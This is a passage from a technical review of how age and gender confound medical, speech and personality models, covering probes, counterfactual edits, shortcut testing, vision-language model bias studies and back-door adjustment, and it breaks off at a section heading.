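Han, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Sounds of COVID-19*, tested the effect of age and gender more directly. They collected coughs, breathing and speech through an app and first trained a model on data in which infected and uninfected people had similar ages and genders. They then selected people from the same pool so that gender was linked to infection: women made up 85% of the uninfected but only 44% of the infected. Both the training and the test data had this link, as they would in an ordinary benchmark. Ages and the total number of people stayed balanced.

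| Data | AUC, everyone | AUC, men | AUC, women | Infected women detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Linked to gender | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 23% |

The overall AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 while the AUC within each gender fell, as in the worked example. The model had learned to treat women as uninfected, so it missed 77% of the infected women. The overall rise is within the margin of error, and the AUC for men is especially uncertain because the linked test set contained only nine uninfected men. The drop in detection among women is much too large to be due to chance.

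Age had a less consistent effect. When Han and colleagues chose only uninfected people over 39, the overall AUC rose to 0.80, but when they chose only those under 39, it was 0.65, lower than with balanced data. Age was informative in both cases because the infected group included people of all ages. A link between age and the label can therefore inflate the score, but the model may not learn to use it.

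Having the same speakers in the training and test sets inflated the score more than gender did. In another experiment, Han and colleagues split the recordings at random, so some people had recordings in both sets. The AUC was 0.90 for those people and 0.70 for everyone else in the test set. CFI-V2 and some depression datasets have a similar overlap. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) proposes isolating this effect by varying how many speakers the two sets share while keeping the size of the training set constant. Models of varying complexity relied on the speaker's identity.

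### Parkinson's disease

Age is a likely confounder in voice tests for Parkinson's disease, because the disease typically begins at around 60 and healthy voices also become less steady with age. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* warns that age may have inflated the AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97 in recent studies. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, a review of 69 studies, found that the median of the best accuracies was above 90% for every type of model. Recruitment by smartphone can make the problem worse. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) points out that younger people are more likely to join such studies. If patients join because of their illness and healthy volunteers join because they like technology, the healthy group will be younger.

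*Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from one such study, in which volunteers held the vowel "aah" for ten seconds into an iPhone. The paper drew three samples from these recordings, each with equal numbers of women and men and of patients and healthy people.

| Sample | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ages not matched | 690 | 69.0% |
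| Ages matched, 50 to 70 only | 452 | 56.9% |
| Ages matched, smaller sample | 100 | 53.0% |

The smaller size of the matched samples may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but seems unlikely to explain all of it. Accuracy fell 12 points when the sample shrank from 690 people to 452 and age matching was introduced, but only 4 points when the sample shrank from 452 to 100. However, accuracy had little room to fall further once it was near 50%.

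It is less certain that age inflated the score by the 12 points. An age shortcut requires an age difference between patients and healthy people, and Akhaddar and colleagues do not give separate ages for these groups in the first sample. They describe that sample as unmatched between men and women (average ages 44 and 51). Limiting everyone to ages 50 to 70 would shrink any age difference between patients and healthy people, but it may also have left out patients whose voices were easier to recognise. Nearly all of the fall was among women, whose F1 dropped from 83% to 61%, while the figure for men was close to chance in both samples.

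### Depression

Experiments on depression show how hard it is to test the prediction with small datasets. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews conducted by an animated interviewer, and its depression labels come from a standard questionnaire. In the training set, 39% of the women and 22% of the men are depressed. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) removed this link between gender and depression by keeping 14 depressed and 14 non-depressed people of each gender. They measured the results on the validation set, which they left unchanged. The F1 of an established audio model fell from 0.627 to 0.539, and they conclude that gender bias in the dataset can lead to overreported performance.

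The score fell after balancing, as predicted, but gender can hardly account for all of the drop. In the validation set, 37% of the women and 31% of the men were depressed. A rule that called every woman depressed and every man healthy would have been right for only 18 of the 35 people, so the shortcut would have helped little there. Balancing also left slightly less training data, and 35 people are too few for a precise result. Of four versions of a model that worked on the raw sound wave, two improved slightly after balancing and two got slightly worse.

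In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews but measured results on the official test set, where depression is about equally common in women (7 of 24) and men (7 of 23). Their method estimates what a model would predict from gender alone and subtracts this from its prediction. F1 rose from 0.626 to 0.644 in one model and from 0.776 to 0.804 in another. A rise is expected because the test set lacks the training data's link between gender and depression. However, the accuracy figures correspond to a gain of only one correct answer out of 47 for each model.

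The predictions changed far more than the scores. Before the correction, the weaker model labelled women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men. Afterwards it labelled men as depressed more often than women, so the method seems to have overcorrected. Hu and colleagues also tried balancing the training data by discarding some people's data, but this lowered F1 in both models even though the test set was balanced. Balancing left only 76 of the 142 people to train on, and the loss of data probably outweighed any benefit.

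*Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) reports better detection of depression among both men and women after training that discourages a network from encoding gender. Gender cannot help a model distinguish depressed people from others of the same gender, so the network may have improved by learning more about depression itself once it relied less on gender.

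### Dementia

Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, controlled the link with gender in both the training and the test data. They worked with transcripts, including descriptions of a picture by 290 people with and without dementia, and set the strength of the link through the ratio

α = P(dementia | woman) / P(dementia | man).

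Half of the people in every sample were women and half had dementia, so α = 4 would give the 80% and 20% in the worked example. The researchers trained a language model at one value of α and tested it at 1/α, which reverses the link between gender and dementia. Performance was best at α = 1, where there is no link, and declined as α moved away from 1 in either direction. A model that did not use gender should have shown no such decline, except by chance.

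However, the model did not rely on gender alone. At α = 0.2, 17% of the women and 83% of the men in the training data had dementia. A rule based only on gender would have been wrong for 83% of the people in the reversed test. The model still scored 0.83 on the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure similar in purpose to the AUC, where guessing would score about 0.5. This suggests that it had learned a good deal about the language of dementia, perhaps because words are a weaker sign of gender than a face or a voice.

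Sheng and colleagues then tried to remove the gender information by setting some of the model's weights (its learned numbers) to zero. They chose weights that changed strongly both when the model learned to detect dementia and when a copy of it learned to detect gender. At α = 0.2, the gap in false alarms between healthy women and healthy men shrank from 0.23 to 0.03. But the score on the reversed test fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80, although the simple prediction was that it would rise. The same weights apparently served both purposes, so removing them made the model somewhat worse at recognising dementia. In some other settings the score did rise. The researchers had to draw repeatedly from a small collection of transcripts to reach the proportions they wanted, so the samples contained many duplicates. Small differences in either direction may therefore not appear in larger datasets.

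## Containing age and gender information versus using it

A model can contain information about a person's gender without using it, and can use it without becoming less accurate. Statements that a model "relies on" age or gender often blur three claims. Encoding means that someone could work out the attribute from the model's features, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Use means that the prediction would change if only the attribute changed. Harm means that this dependence causes errors, or makes the model less accurate for some groups than for others.

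Suppose a personality model reduces each video to two numbers between 0 and 1, a for how lively the gestures are and b for the pitch of the voice, and predicts extraversion as

score = 0.3 + 0.4a + 0b.

Anyone who sees b can guess the speaker's gender fairly well, so the features encode gender. But b has a weight of zero, so a higher voice doesn't change the score. If training had given b a weight of 0.2, the model would use pitch, and so would indirectly use gender. Whether that is harmful depends on the people the model assesses, as with the gender rule in the previous section's example.

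Models built on general-purpose encoders such as CLIP are likely to contain information they do not use, because the encoders' vectors represent many things that a particular task does not need.

Unequal accuracy does not prove that using age or gender information caused harm. A model may do worse on older patients without using age at all, because a disease looks different in them or because few of them were in the training data.

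### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's features contain particular information. Researchers run a trained model on data from many people, record the features from one of its last layers, and train the probe to predict age or gender from them. They keep the original model's weights fixed, so the probe can use only information the features already contain.

Brown and colleagues probed their chest X-ray models for age, and the probe on the effusion model was off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age from X-rays had an error of 6.4 years. The probe therefore achieved about a quarter of that network's improvement over guessing, although the effusion model had not been trained to recognise age.

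A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the attribute. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, probed several models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many of the patients' X-rays showed a chest drain from earlier treatment. When Kale and Bajwa counted only ill patients without a drain, the AUC of one probe fell from 0.79 to 0.60, which suggests that it had partly been recognising the drain. Only 92 such X-rays were available, so the lower figure is rough. A gender probe could also pick up make-up or hairstyle. Conversely, a simple probe can miss information that the features hold in a complicated form.

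In the same study, two of the models encoded information about a disease, rather than a demographic attribute, without using it in their answers. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models answered "no" for all 432 patients who had one. Yet probes on the models' features separated ill from healthy patients with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The information may still have had a slight effect on the models' confidence, since on the first dataset they gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability for ill patients (AUCs of 0.59 and 0.64). Whether a model "uses" information can thus depend on which output a researcher examines.

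Asking a model for a patient's sex is also a poor substitute for a probe, because a model that cannot state the sex may still encode it. *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark for eye images, describes asking multimodal language models for a patient's sex and age group. The models shown were right about 50% of the time for sex and 25% for age, the same as guessing, and *LMOD+* concludes that they have no detectable demographic bias on these images. But other researchers have trained networks to predict sex from photographs of the retina, so the images do contain the information.

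### Input edits

To test whether a model uses age or gender information, an experimenter can edit the input so that the person appears older, younger, or of another gender, and check whether the prediction changes. This test does not require access to the model's internal features. It also does not require a correct label, but without one the experimenter cannot tell whether the edit made the prediction better or worse.

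In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to X-ray models that detect effusions. An image generator produced 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for every combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The researchers also trained some models to be biased. For the strongest sex bias, they discarded about 95% of the ill men and healthy women from the training data, so being female predicted disease.

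An ordinary test could miss this bias. When training and test X-rays came from the same collection, the loss (a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability) was 0.444 for the unaltered model and 0.443 for the biased one. On the edited X-rays, the average loss was 0.594 for the unaltered model and 0.699 for the biased one. In a second collection, the biased model also had a higher loss on the ordinary test, 0.384 compared with 0.335.

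The researchers also counted how often an edit reversed a diagnosis. For models trained on one collection and tested on the other, this happened in 14% of edits with the unaltered model, 16% with the model that had the strongest sex bias and 17% with the model that had the strongest age bias. The differences are small given how severely the training data had been distorted. Either the unaltered model already depended on age and sex, or the generator sometimes also changed signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and recommend using them alongside conventional tests.

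Face edits have the same weakness, and it may be worse for age. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editing models tended to make more unrequested changes to older faces than to younger ones, and several preserved older people's identity less well. If an editing model makes an old face young but also changes its expression or identity, a different personality score does not show that the scoring model responded to age.

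Researchers can compare real images instead of generated ones. *FairLLaVA* (2026) pairs each X-ray with the most similar one from a different age, gender or race group, provided that both have the same recorded findings and their features are similar enough. A large difference in the model's performance within such pairs suggests that it relies on demographic cues. But two patients with the same recorded findings can still differ in how ill they are, so the pairs are less closely matched than an X-ray and a good edit of it.

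Researchers can also edit an image's features instead of the picture itself. Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *CABIN*, convert descriptions such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse" into CLIP's image features and subtract one from the other. The difference gives a direction that represents gender, and they remove it from the features of real images to correct a model. Moving an image's features along the same direction would also test whether the model's prediction depends on gender.

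### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues used shortcut testing to look for harm. They trained many versions of the same model, with more or less age information in their features, and checked whether the versions with more were also less fair. They applied this test to the effusion model.

They first needed a measure of unfairness by age. Among patients with an effusion, they fitted a curve for the probability that the model detects it at each age:

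P(model says "effusion" | age) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + β · age))).

They fitted a second curve to patients without an effusion, where the same probability is the rate of false alarms. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes of the two curves, the unfairness measure, called separation, is

s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2.

A model has s = 0 if its detection and false-alarm rates do not change with age. Brown and colleagues describe s = 0.01 as a performance difference of about 10.5% per decade of age. Strictly, the 10.5% is a change in the odds of a detection or false alarm.

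They then gave the network a second output that predicts age. Both outputs work from the same features, so training for age can change what the features contain. In simplified form, each training step changed the shared part of the network in proportion to

gradient of the disease error + λ × gradient of the age error.

A positive λ pushes the network to store more age information. A negative λ pushes it to remove the information that the age output uses, and λ = 0 leaves the disease model unchanged. The researchers tried 25 values of λ from −0.1 to 0.1 and trained five models with each, starting from different random weights.

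After training, Brown and colleagues froze each of the 125 models and probed it for age again to check that λ had changed the encoding. The probes' age errors covered most of the range between the error of the dedicated age network and that of the constant guess. They then discarded models with an AUC below 0.8 and calculated the rank correlation between the probe's age error and s. A negative correlation means that models with less age information were fairer, which they take as the sign of a shortcut.

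They repeated the procedure on three versions of the training data: the original, the biased version with the widened age gap described earlier, and a balanced version with almost no gap.

| Training data | Average age with / without effusion | AUC | Separation s | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
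| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The AUC and separation in the table are for models without the extra age output. To see what the separation values mean, suppose a model detects half of the effusions in 30-year-olds, detection improves with age, and the slope β₁ equals s. At age 70, the model would detect 52% of effusions with the balanced data, 61% with the original data and 83% with the biased data.

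In the biased data, reducing the age information in the features roughly halved the separation and lowered the AUC only slightly. Brown and colleagues also found that the biased models' higher AUC did not carry over to the original and balanced test sets, as one would expect if it were inflated.

The experiment also shows that a model can encode age without causing harm. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the biased and balanced data whose probes predicted age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was about 24 times as large for the biased data (0.038) as for the balanced data (0.0016), so a probe alone could not have told the fair models from the unfair ones.

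The evidence for a shortcut in the original data is much weaker. Brown and colleagues ran the same test for two other labels. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), fairness did not depend on age information. For a general "abnormal" label, models with more age information were fairer, perhaps because the ordinary model made too little use of age. In the biased data, all three labels showed the shortcut pattern. The p-values also call for some caution because the test counts each trained model as an observation, although all the models were tested on the same patients.

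Brown and colleagues also checked the method on artificial images of handwritten digits with a small red or green square. When the colour was only weakly related to the label, the test wrongly reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 trials, about the rate a 5% significance threshold allows. When the relationship was strong, it found the shortcut in all 50.

### Unequal performance without a clear shortcut

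Brown and colleagues had more reason to suspect an age shortcut in the dermatology model, which sorts photographs of skin problems into 26 conditions and an "other" category. The model was trained on 12,027 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, compared with an age gap of 3 years for effusion.

The features encoded age strongly. The probe's average error was 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for the constant guess and 7.3 for a dedicated age network, so the probe achieved about 60% of the dedicated network's improvement over the constant guess. Performance also differed greatly by age. The separation for acne was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher than in the biased X-ray data, and the model was much more likely to miss acne in older patients.

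Changing the amount of age information did not reliably change the separation (rank correlation −0.18, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably has some main cause other than an age shortcut. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the training data may include too few older people with acne. Differences in the quality of labels or photographs could also matter.

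The result does not rule out a shortcut. The correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, although only the X-ray correlation was significant at the conventional threshold of p = 0.05. Moderate values of λ also had little effect on age encoding in the dermatology models, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

Shortcut testing has other limits. It requires demographic labels and enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. Negative values of λ may remove signs of disease that resemble signs of age, so fairness could change for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Because the method involves retraining, it tests a training procedure more than a particular finished model, and outsiders cannot apply it to commercial systems whose weights and training data are secret.

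### Tests of large vision-language models

For these commercial systems, researchers mostly edit the input or compare accuracy between groups. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They instructed an image model to produce ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups, and to keep the clothes, pose, background and approximate age the same. In a check, 97.9% of the 480 images showed the intended gender and race.

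The researchers showed pairs of versions to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked who earned more, who was better educated and whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked each question twice, with the order reversed, and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model had refused to answer. The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. Gemini's choices about income were on average 43 percentage points away from an even split, equivalent to one group being chosen 93% of the time. That figure includes differences in race as well as gender. A forced choice also exaggerates small preferences, much as counting who ranked higher did for the CFI-V2 scores.

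The models still gave men higher salaries when they saw one picture at a time and chose a salary range. The results for education were less consistent, as GPT-5 tended to favour men when comparing two pictures but women when judging one. In another test, Chen and colleagues added a short biography and asked for an exact salary. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, but the gender gaps were usually smaller than the racial ones and varied by occupation.

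These results support the claim that models use apparent gender. They do not show that the models made errors, because there is no correct answer to which version of the same person earns more, though giving different salaries for identical biographies is plainly unequal treatment. The results also do not test the use of apparent age, which Chen and colleagues tried to keep constant. They caution that the edits may still have slightly changed expression or perceived age.

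The edits also help separate the effect of a face from that of its surroundings. Gemini's salary answers for women and men differed from its overall pattern of answers by 7.5 and 11.7 on the researchers' scale in an earlier benchmark of ordinary photographs, but by 4.2 and 4.7 on the edited photographs. Clothes and backgrounds may account for some of the apparent gender effect in ordinary photographs, although the two benchmarks also show different people.

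Models can respond to a stated age or gender even without an image. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan or skin mole, but never attached an image. Some prompts gave the user's age, sex and race. The study ran each of the 117 combinations of model, image type and description 100 times.

Without a description of the user, Claude always declined to diagnose the mole. When the user was described as a 65-year-old white man, it answered "melanoma" 94 times out of 100. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" made it decline all 100 times. GPT-5.4 named diseases much more often, and its diagnoses varied with age and sex. For brain scans, 98% of its diagnoses for 65-year-old women were meningioma, while 69% of those for men of that age were glioma, another kind of brain tumour. Gemini almost always declined.

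This is strong evidence that Claude and GPT-5.4 use stated attributes, but it does not show that they would respond to signs of age or gender in an image. Diagnosing a patient from a missing image is an error whatever the patient's age. Vohra points out that the test cannot distinguish whether the choice of disease reflects prejudice or accurate knowledge of who gets which illness, since melanoma is more common in older white men.

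Testing models on cases with known diagnoses can help show both whether they use demographic information and whether doing so causes harm. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports 123,552 responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 286 published cases, each presented in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. With basic prompts, there were ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups. Taking the most common of several answers reduced the number to four, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to zero. Because only race and sex varied between versions, the differences suggest that race or sex affected accuracy. But the number of significant differences does not show how large they were, and a gap can remain after it stops being significant.

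Greater sensitivity to age does not necessarily make a model more or less accurate. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how 17 models rated the emotional effect of images when told to answer as an older or a younger person. How strongly a model responded to the stated age was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with how well its ratings matched those of real people. With only 17 models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

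Comparing a model's accuracy across real patient groups can show whether it performs unequally, but not why. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports pronounced bias in CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that learned without explicit disease labels, compared with board-certified radiologists. This is evidence of unequal performance, but the model could have produced the gaps without using demographic cues.

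Kale and Bajwa found no significant differences by sex or age in their five models. They chose 6,048 questions so that every combination of sex and age band had the same mix of seven findings, half present and half absent. This rules out differences in disease mix between groups, a common cause of apparent unfairness. However, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 percentage points or more. Some of the models also performed too poorly for equal accuracy to mean much. One answered "no" to 91% of the questions and was right 52% of the time.

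## Back-door adjustment for recorded age and gender

If a dataset records each person's age and gender, researchers can try to correct a model's predictions for them with back-door adjustment. They estimate the label separately within each demographic group and then average the estimates, weighting every group by its share of the whole dataset:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c).

Here c stands for a value of the confounder, such as "woman" or "man". P(Y | X, c) is the probability of the label among people in group c who have the input X, and P(c) is the proportion of people in that group. The name refers to paths in a causal graph that connect X to Y but start with an arrow into X, such as

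gestures ← gender → label.

The ordinary prediction has nearly the same form:

P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c | X).

Only the weights differ. The ordinary prediction weights each group c by P(c | X), the proportion of people with this input who belong to c, so groups that are more common among those people have more influence on it.

### Adjusting the gesture example

In the earlier example, 80% of women and 20% of men had a high extraversion label, and lively gestures agreed with the label 70% of the time. The table gives the probability of a high label.

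| | Women | Men | Ordinary prediction from gestures | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively gestures | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.636 |
| Few gestures | 0.632 | 0.097 | 0.300 | 0.364 |

Women make up 62% of the people with lively gestures, so the ordinary prediction for such a person is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70. The adjusted prediction weights each gender by its share of the dataset, one half, and comes to 0.636.

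A model that is also given the person's gender would use the first two columns, which produce the earlier gender rule. The adjusted prediction is above one half only for people with lively gestures, so it produces the behavioural rule, which was right 70% of the time on all three kinds of test data.

The meaning of 0.636 depends on how the labels were produced. If they are viewers' impressions, and gestures influence the viewers, the adjusted figures may describe a causal effect. The share of high labels would then be 63.6% if everyone used lively gestures and 36.4% if nobody did, a difference of 27 points. The unadjusted difference is 40 points, partly because women in this example gesture more and get higher labels regardless of their gestures.

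If the label is the person's actual extraversion, 0.636 is not a causal effect, for the same reason that editing a DMSP video would not change the questionnaire score. The formula only reweights the data to produce a prediction that depends less on gender.

Even as a prediction, the figure is too low for a population in which gender and extraversion are unrelated, where 70% of lively people would have a high label. *Causal bootstrapping* (2019) derives different weights for data in which the label y and the confounder c both cause the input. It counts each training example 1/P(y | c) times, so a woman with a high label counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a woman with a low label 1/0.2 = 5 times. After this weighting, high and low labels are equally common in both genders, and a lively person's probability of a high label is 0.70, as it should be. The two methods give the same high-or-low answer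 here, but the difference would matter for DCAN, which predicts a score.

### Conditions on the graph and the records

Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022), in *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, explain the conditions for a causal reading with an example of rain, umbrellas and puddles. Umbrellas and puddles tend to appear together because rain leads to both, but opening an umbrella does not create a puddle. Comparing days with and without umbrellas shows this only if rain is equally common on both kinds of day. In general, the variables chosen for adjustment must meet two conditions, known as the back-door criterion:

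- None of them is an effect of X.
- Together they block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

Holding gender fixed blocks the path gestures ← gender → label. But if extraversion, the label, causes gestures, an arrow also runs directly from the label to the gestures, with no variable in between to hold fixed, so adjusting for gender cannot reveal the true effect of gesturing. An unrecorded confounder, such as the speaker's mood, also leaves a path open.

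Cornille and colleagues warn that adjusting for too many variables can create a spurious correlation. If lively gestures attract viewers, the number of views a video receives is an effect of X and does not belong in the formula. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) also identified cases of "over-adjustment", in which controlling for certain confounders made a text classifier less accurate.

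The records must also be accurate. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), Landeiro and Culotta considered a confounder that a program has to predict, with some errors. These errors weaken the confounder's apparent relationship with the label, so the standard ways of controlling for it are ineffective. The age groups in CFI-V2 are estimated from the first image of each video. Such estimates may be acceptable for labels based on impressions, since viewers react to apparent age, but the person's real age is the relevant one for a questionnaire dataset such as DMSP.

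### The missing combinations

The formula requires P(Y | X, c) for every combination of X and c, so each input must occur in every group. This requirement, called overlap or positivity, holds in the gesture example because there are lively and quiet people among both women and men. It fails for a video that shows the speaker's apparent gender. To adjust the prediction for a woman's video, the formula requires the probability of a high label given this video and the value "man", but the training data contain no such pair.

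*Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020) discusses a similar problem in image captioning. The confounder is the set of visual concepts that a network learned in earlier training. Ordinary prediction weights each concept c by P(c | X), its probability given the picture X. When the picture contains an apple, P(apple | X) is close to 1, so the prediction consists almost entirely of the term for "apple". The paper proposes replacing P(c | X) with P(c) so that every concept contributes to the prediction. However, this also gives weight to combinations with little or no evidence in the data, such as a picture of an apple paired with the concept "broccoli".

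A network will still produce a number for a missing combination, but that number depends on how the network was built and trained. A small logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, shows this. Suppose it receives three features, each coded as +1 or −1: g for lively gestures, v for the gender visible in the video and r for the recorded gender. The model computes

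s = 0.85g + av + br, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

To reproduce the probabilities in the gesture example, a and b must add up to about 1.39. The data cannot show how to divide this total between them, because v and r always agree. At prediction, back-door adjustment keeps v as it is and averages over the two values of r. The result depends heavily on the division:

| Weight a on visible gender | Weight b on recorded gender | Adjusted prediction, lively woman | Adjusted prediction, quiet woman |
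|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

All three models fit the training data equally well. Adjustment completely removes the influence of gender in the top row but has no effect in the bottom row, because the model there takes gender entirely from the video. For back-door adjustment to work on video, something other than the data must therefore push the model to take gender from the record.

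### Adjustment in text classification

*Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) applies back-door adjustment to text classification. It trains a logistic regression on the words a person uses and the recorded confounder. To classify a new person, whose confounder value is unknown, it computes a prediction for each possible value and averages the predictions, weighting each by its value's probability, P(c). The paper uses the formula only to make predictions more robust and explicitly gives it no causal interpretation, since using a word does not cause a person to belong to a class.

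The push comes from a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the small model above, this penalty favours splitting the gender effect equally between a and b, because two weights of 0.69 have a smaller sum of squares than 1.39 and 0. Landeiro and Culotta strengthened the adjustment by coding the recorded confounder as 10 instead of 1. A weight on the record then has ten times the effect for the same penalty, so in the small model only 1/101 of the gender effect, about 1%, would remain with the visible cue. In a real text, many gendered words share the effect, so more of it would remain with them.

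Their main experiment used the tweets of 6,000 people to predict whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the link between gender and city separately in the training and test data. When the two links differed most, the stronger adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the links were the same, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best method. This is the pattern to expect from removing a shortcut.

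In a training sample where 90% of the New Yorkers were men, the adjustment worked as intended: it moved the weights of the words most typical of one gender close to zero and reduced the weights of location-related words only slightly. It also corrected words whose weights had the wrong sign, such as a word associated with New York in the whole sample but with Los Angeles among women and among men separately.

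The benefit was smaller for film reviews. The task was to predict whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only about 18% of the films were, which limited the confounder's influence. Over the two datasets, Landeiro and Culotta compared the stronger adjustment with ordinary logistic regression at 32 differences between the training and test links. The adjustment was significantly better in 19 comparisons and significantly worse in 8.

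### One prediction in place of many

Averaging over two genders takes only two predictions per person, but averaging over hundreds of speakers or objects takes hundreds, which is a lot of computation if each requires a pass through a large network. Many deep-learning methods therefore use the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM), which replaces the average of many predictions with a single prediction from averaged features. Cornille and colleagues compare it to dropout, a technique that uses one full network in place of the average of many networks with some units switched off.

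*Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020) contains a derivation for a model that turns scores into probabilities. For two classes, let s_c be the model's score when the confounder has the value c, and let

p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_c)).

Back-door adjustment requires the arithmetic mean, Σ_c p_c P(c). NWGM instead multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power P(c). It does the same for the probability of the other class, 1 − p_c, and divides so that the two results add up to 1:

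NWGM = Π_c p_c^P(c) / [Π_c p_c^P(c) + Π_c (1 − p_c)^P(c)].

Since p_c / (1 − p_c) = exp(s_c), dividing the top and bottom by the first product gives

NWGM = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_c s_c P(c))).

This is the probability for the average score. If the score is also linear in the confounder's feature vector z_c, as in s_c = u·x + w·z_c, the average can move one step further inside:

Σ_c s_c P(c) = u·x + w·(Σ_c z_c P(c)).

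The model then needs only one averaged vector and one prediction.

The algebra is exact except that it replaces the arithmetic mean with the NWGM. In the gesture example, the two probabilities for a lively person are 0.903 and 0.368, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.636 and an NWGM of 0.700. By coincidence, 0.700 is also the correct probability where gender and extraversion are unrelated, because gender's effects on the two scores cancel exactly. In other cases, the approximation can change the answer. For three equally common groups with probabilities of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2, the arithmetic mean is 0.47 and the NWGM is 0.80.

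According to *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025), the approximation works for many distributions, especially if the averaged values do not vary too much or there are many of them. But a strong confounder makes the prediction vary a lot between groups, so the approximation is least reliable where adjustment matters most.

The linearity condition is also hard to meet in a deep network. *CouCE* (2026), a method for learning which images are similar, justifies moving the average inside by arguing that its similarity function is approximately linear in the confounder within the range its stored vectors cover. In DCAN, the adjusted features pass through further attention layers and a small network before they become trait scores, so moving the average inside gives only an approximation.

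Approximating the average is hardly necessary for recorded age and gender. The CFI-V2 labels described earlier (three racial groups, two genders and eight age groups) form at most 48 combinations. DCAN's large encoders stay fixed, so only the smaller layers on top of them would have to run 48 times to compute the exact average.

### Confounder dictionaries

To average a confounder's features, a network needs a vector for each of the confounder's values. A confounder dictionary stores these vectors. Cornille and colleagues describe an early version in VC R-CNN, an image model trained to predict one object in a picture from another. Its dictionary holds one vector for each object class, the average of the features of all examples of that class. For each prediction, the model compares the features of the object being predicted with every entry to get attention scores, which are positive and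 add up to 1. It multiplies each entry by its score and by the frequency of the class, adds the results, and joins the sum to the features of the other object.

Cornille and colleagues found that the dictionary calculation does not match the back-door formula without further assumptions. Suppose rain clouds and sprinklers both confound the relationship between umbrellas and puddles. The formula has a term for each of four cases: both present, neither present, only the cloud, and only the sprinkler. The dictionary has only two terms, one for the cloud being present and one for the sprinkler being present. The two calculations agree, apart from scaling, if the confounders are independent and the average of their vectors identifies every combination uniquely. Demographic groups avoid this problem if each person belongs to exactly one combination of age, gender and race.

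Later methods kept the design but changed what the entries represent. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) uses typical scenes as entries, so that an emotion recognition model depends less on a person's surroundings. Subject Causal Intervention (SuCI) uses speakers, and DCAN uses demographic groups and words.

### SuCI: a dictionary of speakers

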